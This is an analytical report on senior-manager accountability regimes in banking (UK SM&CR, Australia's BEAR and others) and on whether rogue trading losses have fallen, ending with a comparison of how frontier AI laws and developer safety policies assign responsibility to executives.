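The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed employees of its member firms every year. According to figures quoted by the PRA, the share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is better evidence than the PRA's own survey in one respect, because the question did not mention the regime and most employees had no stake in its success. However, the board surveyed a wider range of staff over time, which may account for part of the rise. Most of the firms the FCA interviewed had also already started trying to change their culture before the regime arrived, partly because of past misconduct and new rules on pay.

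Pay records come closest to showing what firms did, because they start two years before the regime. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the bonus of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents. The PRA could not confirm from these data that the SM&CR had any effect beyond that of its earlier rules on pay.

Firms have reported few breaches of the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 104 reports about certified staff and 16 about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts in total. The PRA thought these numbers modest. They could reflect good behaviour or firms' reluctance to report their own executives.

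The regime has changed how supervisors work. In letters sent after important meetings with a firm, the PRA increasingly asks it to name the senior manager who will deal with each main risk. In a 2019 internal survey, around 70 per cent of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Naming a responsible executive might have made a difference at UBS, where nobody had to test whether managers had fixed the missing reports that auditors complained about in 2010.

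### More care and more caution

Eleanore Hickman and Alan Brener, two legal academics, interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), they report that interviewees agreed that firms kept better records and that accountability had improved, but disagreed about whether culture and professionalism had. Interviewees also had the impression that firms had put great effort into the regime in 2016, and that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere.

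*Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener's shorter account of the interviews, reports that some people saw more conscientious decisions, while others saw managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said that the industry had become more averse to risk, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about what paperwork the regulators expected. Before the regime started, Andrew Bailey had worried that executives would collect documents to prove their diligence. They do seem to collect more documents, although most of those asked also say that behaviour has improved.

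More caution can be useful or harmful. Managers at Barings, Allfirst and UBS were far too relaxed about improbable profits, so it helps if a head of trading now insists on an explanation for them. But a manager who rejects a sound new product for fear of a penalty harms customers and shareholders. The surveys covered risk aversion in general, so they can't show which kind of caution has increased. The FCA found that some firms had tightened their approval of new products, and did not regard this as a bad outcome if the firms struck the right balance.

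Two other predicted harms have mostly not appeared. Firms told the FCA that an early culture of fear had largely gone by 2019. In the PRA's survey, 83 per cent of respondents said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill, though a few had trouble recruiting heads of operations, whose responsibilities are very broad. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". They were more worried about regulatory references. Some former employees challenge unfavourable comments, so firms may keep references vague, which makes it easier for a trader with a bad record to move to another firm.

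People disagree about whether the shortage of penalties weakens the regime. Hickman argued in 2022 that inconsistent messages and hesitant application were limiting what the regime could achieve. Hickman (2023) added that companies are more cost-effective targets for the FCA than individuals, because they have more money and take a case less personally. But she acknowledged that there might be few cases because the regime was preventing bad behaviour. The Transparency Task Force, one of the few respondents from outside the industry, told the Treasury in 2023 that the regime had failed to meet its main aims, mostly because regulators were reluctant to use their powers.

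In the later interviews, opinion was split on whether the lack of enforcement was a sign of failure, and Hickman and Brener concluded that it mattered little to the participants except as a signal. That is some cause for concern, because a signal can weaken over time. If executives took care in 2016 because they expected penalties, they may no longer expect any after ten years with very few.

Culture is also hard to judge from outside. Keller and Kokkinis argue in *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* that the regime can help supervisors identify the visible layer of a good culture, such as how people behave. Société Générale's control staff mostly followed their procedures, so an outsider checking visible behaviour might well have been satisfied.

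### Australia's version

The Australian government announced the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) in its 2017–18 budget, in response to a parliamentary committee's report on the banks, as the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2019) recounts. It applied to the largest banks from July 2018 and to other deposit-takers a year later. The Actuaries Institute published a commentary on the proposal that noted its close resemblance to the British rules. As in Britain, each bank had to write down what its senior people were responsible for and map how their jobs fitted together. BIS's *When the music stops*, a comparison of several countries' rules from 2023, shows where the two regimes differed:

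| | Britain (SM&CR) | Australia (BEAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a senior person | The regulators must approve the candidate first | The bank registers the person with the supervisor |
| Non-executive directors | Only those with particular roles, such as the chairs of the board and its committees | All |
| Risk-takers below senior level | The bank must certify them every year | No equivalent |
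| What the person must take reasonable steps to prevent | A breach of regulatory requirements by the bank | Anything that would harm the bank's prudential standing or reputation |
| Deferral of bonuses | Separate rules, older than the SM&CR | Part of the regime itself |

The Australian duty could be easier to apply to a rogue trading loss. The British regulator must first prove that the bank broke a rule, whereas the Australian regulator appears to need to show only that the loss damaged the bank's standing and that the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

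Deferring pay addresses the problem of short-term bonuses, which Goodhart stressed. The Australian proposal would have required banks to hold back a minimum share of pay for up to four years. A four-year delay would have outlasted the concealment at Barings, National Australia Bank, Société Générale and UBS, so managers would still have been waiting for bonuses based on false profits when the losses came out. It would have been too short at Allied Irish Banks, Daiwa and Sumitomo.

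BEAR delayed bonuses but did not limit them. The Conversation's *The government's bank reforms wouldn't have saved us a royal commission* criticised it for leaving in place the bonuses and commissions that rewarded staff for bad advice and bad loans. A royal commission was investigating such misconduct when BEAR began, and later recommended extending BEAR to the rest of the financial industry. CHOICE's *Did the banking royal commission change anything?* lists the resulting Financial Accountability Regime among the commission's key recommendations. That regime replaced BEAR for banks on 15 March 2024. It also covers insurers and pension funds and adds conduct obligations, which the conduct regulator and the banking supervisor enforce together.

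### How accountability might change behaviour

The most detailed study of BEAR is *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), by Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University in Sydney. They combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. The interviewees worked in risk, compliance and assurance (checking that controls work), and 18 of them were "accountable persons" under the regime, according to *Risk Governance*, Sheedy's slides on the project.

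The theory behind the study relies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") and slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Fast thinking is prone to overconfidence, groupthink and short-termism. Sheedy expected accountability to work as follows:

1. The law makes a named executive responsible for part of the bank.
2. The executive comes to expect that people who matter will judge his or her decisions, and will reward or punish them. Psychologists call this "felt accountability".
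3. An executive who expects to be judged thinks more slowly. He or she looks for more information, anticipates objections and reads risk reports properly.
4. Junior staff copy the executive, and habits that enough people repeat become the bank's culture.

Experiments on accountability, some of them with auditors, support the third step. When Adoboli told his supervisor at UBS that he had made $6 million by breaking a limit, the supervisor congratulated him before reminding him of the rule. A supervisor who expected to have to justify that conversation might have asked to see the trades.

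Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh concluded that BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that this led them to manage risk more actively and diligently. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that interviewees said problems got solved because somebody now had to solve them, and that committees were less prone to groupthink because their members knew individuals would be held to account. Senior managers consulted the risk and compliance departments more often. The main complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps, and there was little sign of excessive fear, stress or trouble with recruitment. Banks that had embraced the regime reported larger improvements than the others.

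These interviewees were better placed than most to judge. Risk and compliance staff see whether executives read their reports, whereas executives asked about their own diligence will naturally vouch for it. But the regime gave risk and compliance departments more influence, so their staff had a reason to like it.

In the survey, accountable persons felt more accountable than other respondents without suffering excessive stress, according to an early summary by Sheedy. But they also held the most senior jobs, and might have felt more closely watched under any rules. The researchers would have needed to survey the same people before July 2018 to separate the effect of the regime from that of seniority.

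The timing causes a similar problem. BEAR began in the middle of the royal commission, when bank executives were facing public anger about their industry whatever the law said. Canestrari-Soh argues that the regime amplified banks' response to scandals. When a money-laundering scandal broke at Westpac in late 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls and spent more on them, because their executives now feared the same consequences. He thinks banks might not have approved some of this spending before BEAR. That is plausible, but a scandal at a competitor can prompt a review without such a law, as it did in 2008, when UBS reviewed its defences against rogue traders a few months after the Société Générale loss.

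He also thought the effect might fade as memories of the scandals did. By February 2021 the Australian supervisor had not yet brought a case under BEAR, and some people thought the law's design would make it difficult to bring one. He pointed out that the regime relied mainly on boards to hold executives to account, and that Westpac's chief executive and chairman had both left. Executives also leave after scandals where no such regime exists, as Oswald Grübel did at UBS in 2011.

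In both countries, people reported changes in behaviour even though regulators had punished almost nobody. A written responsibility and the possibility of a penalty may be enough to make an executive more careful, as the theory of felt accountability predicts. But people may also have given these answers because they had learned what regulators and researchers hoped to hear.

### Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore

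Other financial centres have adopted parts of the model. Ireland's version, which became law in 2023, is the closest to Britain's. It includes statements of responsibilities and a duty of responsibility, but it covers all non-executive directors. PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, written for the Swiss government as it considered its own regime after the Credit Suisse crisis, says that Ireland's rules for senior executives would apply from July 2024 to about 150 banks, insurers and investment firms. Hong Kong has required securities firms since 2016 to name a manager in charge of each core function, and its banking regulator set similar expectations for banks' securities business in 2017. Older banking law covers the banks' other business. Singapore chose guidelines instead of a law. They took effect in 2021 and exclude non-executive directors because the regulator wanted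 to concentrate on the people who run a firm day to day. The BIS paper found that, whatever their form, the rules depend on the regulator's willingness to act against senior people.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare banks inside an accountability regime with banks outside one. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for pay rules, and found changes that a survey of bankers could easily have missed. Britain removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, while the EU kept its own, which rarely constrained banks outside Britain. Yerramilli (2025) compared British and EU banks before and after the change and found no significant increase in the extreme risks that policymakers had feared bigger bonuses would bring. But British banks borrowed more relative to their capital, and their shares became more sensitive to movements in the whole market.

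The SM&CR would be harder to study in the same way. It began in March 2016, three months before Britain voted to leave the EU, and that vote affected British banks far more than the European banks they would be compared with. Bankers' pay had also changed. According to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a Bank of England working paper, many countries had required banks since the financial crisis to defer part of each bonus and pay it in shares. In Australia, researchers could compare the largest banks with the rest in the year when BEAR covered only the largest, but the royal commission published its final report during that year.

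They would also need a measure other than large rogue trading losses, which are too rare to compare over a few years. Banks keep records of how often supervisors follow up a broken trading limit and how long managers take to fix a problem that auditors have found. A regulator could collect these records of managers' behaviour from firms before and after a regime applies to them. Ireland may offer the best opportunity to do this. Its central bank intends to extend the rules for senior executives beyond the first 150 firms, and to publish a report on how well the framework has worked after three years. If it gathers such records from the firms not yet covered, it could make the comparison that Britain and Australia lack.

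## Whether rogue trading losses fell

No company has reported a clear rogue trading loss of more than $1 billion since UBS discovered Kweku Adoboli's positions in September 2011, whereas five did so between 1995 and 2011. At least four smaller losses, each above $50 million, have become public since the UBS case. Losses above $1 billion are so rare that chance could explain much of the fall. If the fall is real, it has several possible causes besides the three regulatory responses.

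### The cases since 2012

A case belongs on the list below if an employee traded beyond his or her authority and hid it from the employer, the loss was at least $50 million, and the employer discovered it in 2012 or later. An allegation by the employer is enough, because some cases never reach a court. By early December 2026, four known cases fit:

| Discovered | Firm | Loss | How long concealment lasted | Disguise |
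|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nidera, a Dutch grain trader | $188 million to $200 million | 3 to 5 years | overstated stocks and forward contracts |
| 2019 | Petro-Diamond Singapore, an oil trader owned by Mitsubishi | $314 million to $320 million | about 8 months | bets made to look like hedges |
| 2022 | Macquarie, London branch | $58 million | 20 months | more than 400 fictitious trades |
| 2024 | Shinhan Securities, South Korea | 130 billion won (about $95 million) | about 2 months | fictitious swaps |

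The four firms together lost about $660 million, less than a third of what UBS lost in 2011. Two of them were commodity traders, which neither the Basel capital rules nor the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime covers.

A single biofuels trader caused Nidera's losses. Biofuels News' *New investigative report launched on Nidera's biofuels trading loss* says they built up over three years, while Biofuels Digest's *Nidera exits biofuel trading after rogue trader loses $188 million net* (2016) says five years. Reuters' *China's COFCO makes painful cuts in drive to lead global* describes the losses as unauthorised trading losses that Nidera's Chinese owner inherited.

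Mitsubishi found the Petro-Diamond losses while trying to locate a trader who had not returned from holiday, according to BusinessLive's *Mitsubishi trader loses $320m in dubious deals in oil derivatives* (2019). This lends some support to compulsory leave, although nobody had planned the absence as a check. The trader denied wrongdoing through a lawyer, according to The Jakarta Post's *Mitsubishi to shut Singapore oil trading unit after unauthorised losses* (2019).

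Shinhan's desk was supposed to provide liquidity in exchange-traded funds by standing ready to buy and sell them. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it went beyond this mandate to seek profits and lost heavily around 5 August 2024, when the Korean market plunged. Further trades reportedly deepened the losses, and the desk recorded fictitious swaps to hide them. Staff found the false entries when they closed the quarterly accounts, according to Daum's *Shinhan Securities CEO offers 'sincere apology' for $95 million ETF scandal*. The trader's department head took part, and Financial News (2025) reports that an appeal court sentenced both men to two and a half years in prison.

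Some of the failures at Shinhan resembled those at Société Générale. The Korean regulator found that Shinhan had gone a long time without the required head of derivatives operations, and that one department had exceeded its net position limits by up to four times without the risk unit correcting it, according to MDToday's *Korean Regulator Issues Warning to Shinhan Securities Over Derivatives Violations*.

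The largest recent trading losses were authorised, so they don't meet the definition of rogue trading. The investment firm Archegos lost about $10 billion in 2021, and the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost about $35 billion in 2026, on positions that the people in charge had chosen. Hin Leong, a Singapore oil trader that collapsed in 2020 after hiding about $800 million of losses, doesn't meet the definition either, because its founder had ordered the concealment to deceive its lenders.

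The commodity trader Trafigura said in October 2024 that it could lose up to $1.1 billion because employees in its Mongolian fuel business had manipulated documents and hidden overdue debts. The list leaves this case out because it was mainly a concealed credit loss rather than a hidden bet on prices, but a slightly wider definition would include it. A copper loss at Mitsubishi in 2024 and a problem with trading models at the hedge fund Two Sigma also seem hard to classify, judging by headlines under Risk.net's *Loss data* tag.

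The list is probably incomplete, since a private company can often absorb a $50 million loss without announcing it. Even so, four cases in almost fifteen years is few compared with the number in 2007 and 2008. Besides Société Générale, Krawiec lists losses from those years at Caisse d'Epargne (€600 million), Crédit Agricole (€250 million), the broker MF Global ($141.5 million), Morgan Stanley ($120 million) and Credit Suisse (2.86 billion Swiss francs). Her list is broader than the one above, since some of these losses involved traders who overvalued their positions.

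She attributes the cluster partly to the financial crisis, because sharp market swings expose hidden positions. March 2020 is informative for the same reason. Share prices fell by about a third within weeks at the start of the pandemic, which would have made a large secret bet on rising prices hard to fund, yet no case on the scale of Kerviel's came to light.

### Whether the gap could be chance

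The five losses above $1 billion were at Barings and Daiwa in 1995, Sumitomo in 1996, Société Générale in 2008 and UBS in 2011. Five in the 18 years from 1995 to 2012 is a rate of about 0.28 a year. At that rate, the 14 years from 2013 to 2026 would bring 3.9 more. If the losses are independent of each other and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing none is:

e^(−3.9) ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

This overstates the evidence, because it treats 0.28 as the true rate when it is an estimate from five events. It is fairer to assume that the rate never changed, so each of the five losses was equally likely to fall in any of the 32 years. The chance that all five fell in the first 18 is then (18/32)⁵, or 5.6 per cent.

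Starting the count with Barings also inflates the rate of large losses. People date the modern history of rogue trading from 1995 because Barings collapsed that year, so the first year was certain to contain a large loss, whereas a randomly chosen starting date would usually come some years before one. The simplest correction is to start counting the day after the collapse. Ending the earlier period in 2012 causes a similar problem, because that is soon after the last big loss.

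The result also depends on whether JPMorgan's 2012 "London Whale" loss is counted. Managers had approved the strategy, but the desk overvalued its positions. Anyone who counts it should probably also count Credit Suisse's 2008 loss, which involved overvalued positions too, and apply an equally wide definition to Trafigura. The table shows how much these choices matter. Its last two columns give the chance of so few losses since 2013 if nothing had changed, using each of the two calculations.

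| How to count | Losses to 2012 | Losses since | Expected since, at the old rate | Chance, treating the old rate as exact | Chance, allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From January 1995 | 5 | 0 | 3.9 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| From the day after Barings collapsed | 4 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| From 1995, with JPMorgan | 6 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| From 1995, with JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Trafigura | 7 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
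| From January 1980, original five | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 12% | 17% |

Starting the series earlier can strengthen the case that losses fell. Two Japanese oil companies, Showa Shell and Kashima Oil, disclosed losses of about $1.5 billion each on currency contracts in 1993 and 1994. If both count as rogue trading, a series that starts in 1993 has seven losses in 20 years, a higher rate than in the series that starts in 1995. The years before 1993 appear to have had fewer losses partly because $1 billion was a much larger sum then. Goodhart reproduces a magazine's list of 21 notable operational losses from 1974 to 1998. The magazine attributes four to rogue traders, and only two of those, Barings and Daiwa, exceeded $1 billion.

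Because of inflation, a billion dollars in 2026 buys roughly half what it did in 1995, so a fraud of the same real size should now cross the billion-dollar threshold more easily. This makes the absence of such losses after 2012 somewhat more striking.

The present gap in reported rogue trading losses above $1 billion has lasted a little over fifteen years, but an earlier gap, from June 1996 to January 2008, lasted more than eleven and a half. An observer at the end of 2007 could have credited the Basel Committee's 1998 guidance with ending very large frauds, shortly before Jérôme Kerviel built his biggest position. A fall in losses is more likely than not, but these numbers alone are not enough to be confident of it.

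Traders hid losses for about ten years at Sumitomo and at least eleven at Daiwa, so a fraud that began in 2016 could still be undiscovered. However, if new frauds began at a steady rate and took equally long to find, discoveries would also arrive at a steady rate. Long concealment would therefore explain the gap in discoveries only if traders had become better at hiding losses, but none of the three most recent cases lasted two years.

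When Britain's senior managers regime began in March 2016, four and a half years had already passed without a large loss, so the regime cannot have started the gap. At the old rate, the chance of a gap that long was about 29 per cent, so it is possible that nothing had changed by 2016 and that the regime then kept losses down. But it covers firms operating in Britain, and only two of the five large losses, at Barings and UBS, involved a British bank or a London office, so it can't explain why Paris, New York and Tokyo have had none during the gap.

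### What the loss databases show

Banks record far more operational losses than the press reports, so their shared databases offer a second way to check whether losses fell. The largest is ORX's. *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (ORX, 2026) covers 79 banks and draws on nearly 1.3 million recorded events with total losses of €674 billion. Annual operational losses fell to a five-year low in 2025. They had already dropped to €13.8 billion in 2024, from an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years, according to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*.

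Most of that fall was unrelated to rogue trading. ORX attributes it to fewer problems with conduct, such as mis-selling, and fewer problems with processing transactions, and suggests that digital systems may have helped. The number of frauds by outsiders stayed high over the same period.

Trading and investment businesses accounted for 6 per cent of loss events from 2017 to 2022, according to ORX's *Fraud drives frequency in operational risk losses*, but 22 per cent of losses by value in 2021, according to Financial IT. Losses in trading are therefore rarer than in retail banking but much larger on average. Neither percentage measures rogue trading, because both include fines and processing errors as well as unauthorised trades.

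The totals help to rule out the possibility that banks have suffered huge rogue trading losses without disclosing them. A loss as large as Société Générale's €4.9 billion would have made up more than a third of all the losses ORX's member banks reported in 2024. The database does not include losses that nobody has discovered.

Public records also suggest that rogue trading now makes up a smaller share of operational risk losses. *Op risk data*, a Risk.net column that uses ORX's collection of public cases, said that "internal fraud burns fewer fingers" but that the threat remained. Internal fraud includes theft and bribery as well as unauthorised trading. *JP Morgan's Athena, basis risk and mis-selling* (2017) notes that most extreme losses since the financial crisis had come from the way banks treated clients and markets, and that a mis-selling fine at Goldman Sachs was the largest loss of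 2016. Fines rose so much after 2008 that rogue trading's share would have shrunk even if traders had kept losing as much as before.

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 121 banks in 17 countries, 119 of which supplied loss records. The exercise was the first international attempt to collect all four kinds of information that banks used in their own models. It provides a starting point, but as a single exercise carried out in 2008, it cannot show what happened to losses after the crisis.

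The largest banks report individual operational losses to the US Federal Reserve for its stress tests. These records would help researchers judge whether rogue trading losses fell, but they are confidential, so outsiders depend on published research by the Federal Reserve's economists. That research mostly covers all operational losses together, and large rogue trading losses are too few to analyse separately.

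### What predicts operational losses

If regulation reduced rogue trading by improving controls, banks with better controls should have fewer losses. Research moderately supports that link, but provides much less evidence on whether regulation improved controls.

In a Federal Reserve study, Curti and Migueis found that banks' past losses helped to predict later ones. This may be because the quality of a bank's controls persists, but it may also be because the bank stays in a risky line of business. The study did not test whether new rules changed banks' losses.

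Anna Chernobai and her colleagues studied publicly reported losses at American financial institutions from 1980 to 2005. According to the summary in *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (2020), they found that internal fraud was more frequent at firms with a high market value, rapidly growing liabilities or financial distress, and less frequent at older firms. Rapid growth is a plausible cause, since a bank can hire traders faster than it can hire people to check them. The link with market value is harder to interpret, because large firms employ more people who could commit fraud and the press is more likely to report it when they do.

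That study ended before Basel II took effect, so it can't show whether the capital charge made a difference, but it does suggest where supervisors should look. Krawiec similarly wanted examiners to spend more time on businesses that were growing fast or had earnings from improbable sources, and both were true of Adoboli's desk at UBS.

The same summary reports that Cope and colleagues (2012) found larger internal fraud losses in countries where the law was more favourable to insider trading, and smaller ones where constraints on executive power were stronger. This is the most encouraging result for accountability rules, which are one way to constrain executives. However, countries that constrain executives also tend to have better courts, a freer press and stricter auditors, so comparing countries cannot easily separate the effects of each. These constraints also have little to do with whether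 a head of trading has signed a statement of responsibilities.

None of this research can estimate how much capital charges, guidelines or personal duties reduce rogue trading. An estimate would require banks that became subject to a rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their controls, and enough cases to compare.

### Other explanations for a fall

Banks now do less trading for their own profit. In the United States, the Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars banks from most short-term trading with their own money. Banks did not have to comply fully until July 2015, but several closed their proprietary trading desks well before then, so the timing fits a fall in rogue trading losses that began after 2011.

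The Volcker rule would probably not have closed Kerviel's or Adoboli's desk. It allows banks to buy and sell for customers, hold securities for that purpose and hedge the resulting risks, and the two men's authorised work was mostly of this kind. It also largely exempts foreign banks' trading outside the United States. The rule may still have made secret bets easier to spot at American banks, because a desk that is not allowed to speculate has fewer innocent explanations for a sudden large profit.

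Capital rules for market risk may have done more to reduce rogue trading losses. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee made banks hold much more capital against their trading positions, partly by requiring them to calculate possible losses under the conditions of a past crisis. European banks had to comply from the end of 2011. The higher requirement still did not cover hidden positions, but it made ordinary trading less profitable, and many banks cut back, leaving fewer traders who could hide positions. UBS, for example, shrank its investment bank sharply after 2011, partly under pressure from the Swiss regulator.

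Changes to derivatives trading also make some fictitious transactions harder to fake. Governments agreed in 2009 that standard swaps should go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and record both sides of each trade. In 2016, regulators began requiring banks to exchange collateral on many swaps that were not cleared this way. A trader who invents a swap with another bank now has to explain why the clearing house has no record of it, or why no collateral has changed hands.

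Clearing is a limited explanation for any fall in losses, because Nick Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli made their real bets mostly in futures, which already went through clearing houses. They hid these bets with secret accounts, trades with other parts of the same bank, or trades that would not settle for some time. Clearing gives a rogue trader fewer ways to hide bets, but Shinhan's desk still recorded non-existent swaps in 2024.

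Surveillance has improved as well. Software can count each trader's cancelled transactions, compare profits with the risk the desk reports, and search e-mails for suspicious phrases, all of which would have been too expensive in 1995. The losses at Société Générale and UBS might have led banks to buy it even without any guidance. It is not always effective. Compliance Monitor's *Junior trader hid losses in 420 fake trades to avoid disappointing supervisors* reports that the trader at Macquarie got round four control systems while working from home during the pandemic. The bank would have prevented the trades or found them sooner if it had properly followed up recommendations from earlier reviews.

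Luck with markets may also have played a part. A trader who hides a loss and doubles his bet escapes detection if prices recover in time, and after 2011 they often did. American shares regained their losses of early 2020 within about five months. A trader who had secretly bet on rising prices and could fund the position through the worst weeks might have closed it at a profit, leaving the fraud undiscovered. Such recoveries would make the number of discovered frauds fall faster than the number of frauds.

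These explanations overlap, and several of the changes they describe began between 2009 and 2013, when regulators were also issuing new guidance on trading controls. Because there have been no very large losses since then to compare, nobody can say precisely how much each one contributed.

### Which of the three responses helped

**Capital against operational risk** probably did little to prevent rogue trading. UBS was already subject to the Basel II charge during most of the time Adoboli was hiding his trades, and the charge gave managers little reason to look for him. The charge has not been seriously tested as a cushion either. UBS easily absorbed its loss in 2011, and none of the four later losses seems to have threatened the firm's parent group. If any capital rule reduced the number of rogue traders, it was more likely the higher charge for market risk, which regulators introduced for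 other reasons.

Guidance on trading controls is the most likely of the three responses to have reduced losses. Regulators published specific advice from 2008 to 2011, and banks needed some years to act on it, so the timing is about right. The guidance also deals directly with how traders hide positions. Concealment lasted two months at Shinhan and 20 months at Macquarie, compared with two and a half years or more in most earlier cases, and a fraud that ends sooner usually costs less. However, two cases are weak evidence, and quarterly accounts would have exposed a fictitious swap well before the guidelines existed. It is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the guidance and how much from software and banks' fear of a loss like Société Générale's.

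Britain's personal accountability regime for senior managers, which began in March 2016, has had no visible effect on the record of losses, and it is too early to expect one. Firms say that senior managers take more care, which may have prevented some frauds or stopped them early. But the period without large losses began before the regime and covers countries far beyond Britain, and Macquarie's trader worked in London while the regime was in force. Large rogue trading losses with a British connection arose about once every nine years between 1995 and 2012. At that rate, even if the regime had ended them completely when it began, Britain would need about 27 years without one, until 2043, before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 per cent standard.

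## Named responsibility in AI rules and proposals

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main rules for these companies in California, New York and the European Union require them to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but none makes an executive personally liable if the company fails to do so. Most proposals from 2026 would also penalise only the company. Britain has gone further in two related fields. The SM&CR covers executives whose financial firms use AI, and managers of online services can go to prison under the Online Safety Act.

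### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

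The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies covered by the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

| Rules | Is a person named? | Who approves that person? | Who faces a penalty? |
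|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody | The developer: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, text signed in 2025 | The developer had to designate "senior personnel" | The developer | The developer: up to $10 million, then up to $30 million for later violations |
| New York, text that replaced it in 2026 | Only contacts for official inquiries, and large owners | The developer | The developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
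| EU code of practice | The developer gives roles to a board committee, executives and an auditor | The developer | The developer, under the AI Act: up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the "internal governance practices" used to put it into effect. The developer could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee, without naming a responsible person. The maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

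California's act does make it harder for executives to remain unaware of dangers. A large developer must give employees who manage the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any whom a report accuses. At UBS, by contrast, reports about Kweku Adoboli's trading desk went to a supervisor who no longer ran it. But the California act does not penalize an officer who reads a report and does nothing.

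The California act also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The company would pay the penalty for a violation, whereas in Britain the FCA fined Achilles Macris and Jes Staley personally for letting the regulator be misled.

New York came closer to requiring developers to name a responsible person. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required each developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity",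 and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement omits the requirement to designate senior personnel and cuts the maximum fines by 90 per cent.

This was a small loss for personal accountability, because the earlier text set no penalty for the designated people and gave regulators no role in choosing them. Investigators would at least have known whom to question first.

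Under the New York State Senate bill, a large developer must instead file a statement that names three contacts for official inquiries, none of whom has to be a senior manager. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will collect these statements and can write further reporting rules. The department already requires a bank's chief executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement on whether the bank complies with its cybersecurity rules. The new office might seek something similar from AI developers, though the bill doesn't mention personal certification.

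The EU code divides up responsibility in the most detail. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, presumes that a large company has met the commitment if it assigns these roles:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage them.
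- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks the arrangements and reports to the board.

A bank separates its trading desks, risk department and auditors in much the same way, and an SM&CR responsibilities map would show a similar structure. Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But no regulator vets the head of research or the chief risk officer, and the commitment includes no penalty for either of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models against the company.

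### What developers promise in their own policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve contain something on accountability, but they differ in how clearly they identify who decides whether a model is safe to release:

| Developer | Who decides or is responsible |
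|---|---|
| Cohere | The chief scientist, to whom the chief executive delegates the final decision |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | Senior leadership, after a report to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel |
| Meta | "A leadership team" |
| G42 | A four-person governance board oversees frontier models |
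| Naver | The board or its risk management committee |
| xAI | Designated "risk owners" |

After a failure at Cohere, an investigator would know to question the chief scientist. At Meta or Amazon, each member of the responsible group could blame the others, an excuse that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards named after *Murder on the Orient Express*. Cohere's arrangement has a different weakness, because a chief scientist normally also wants the company's research to succeed.

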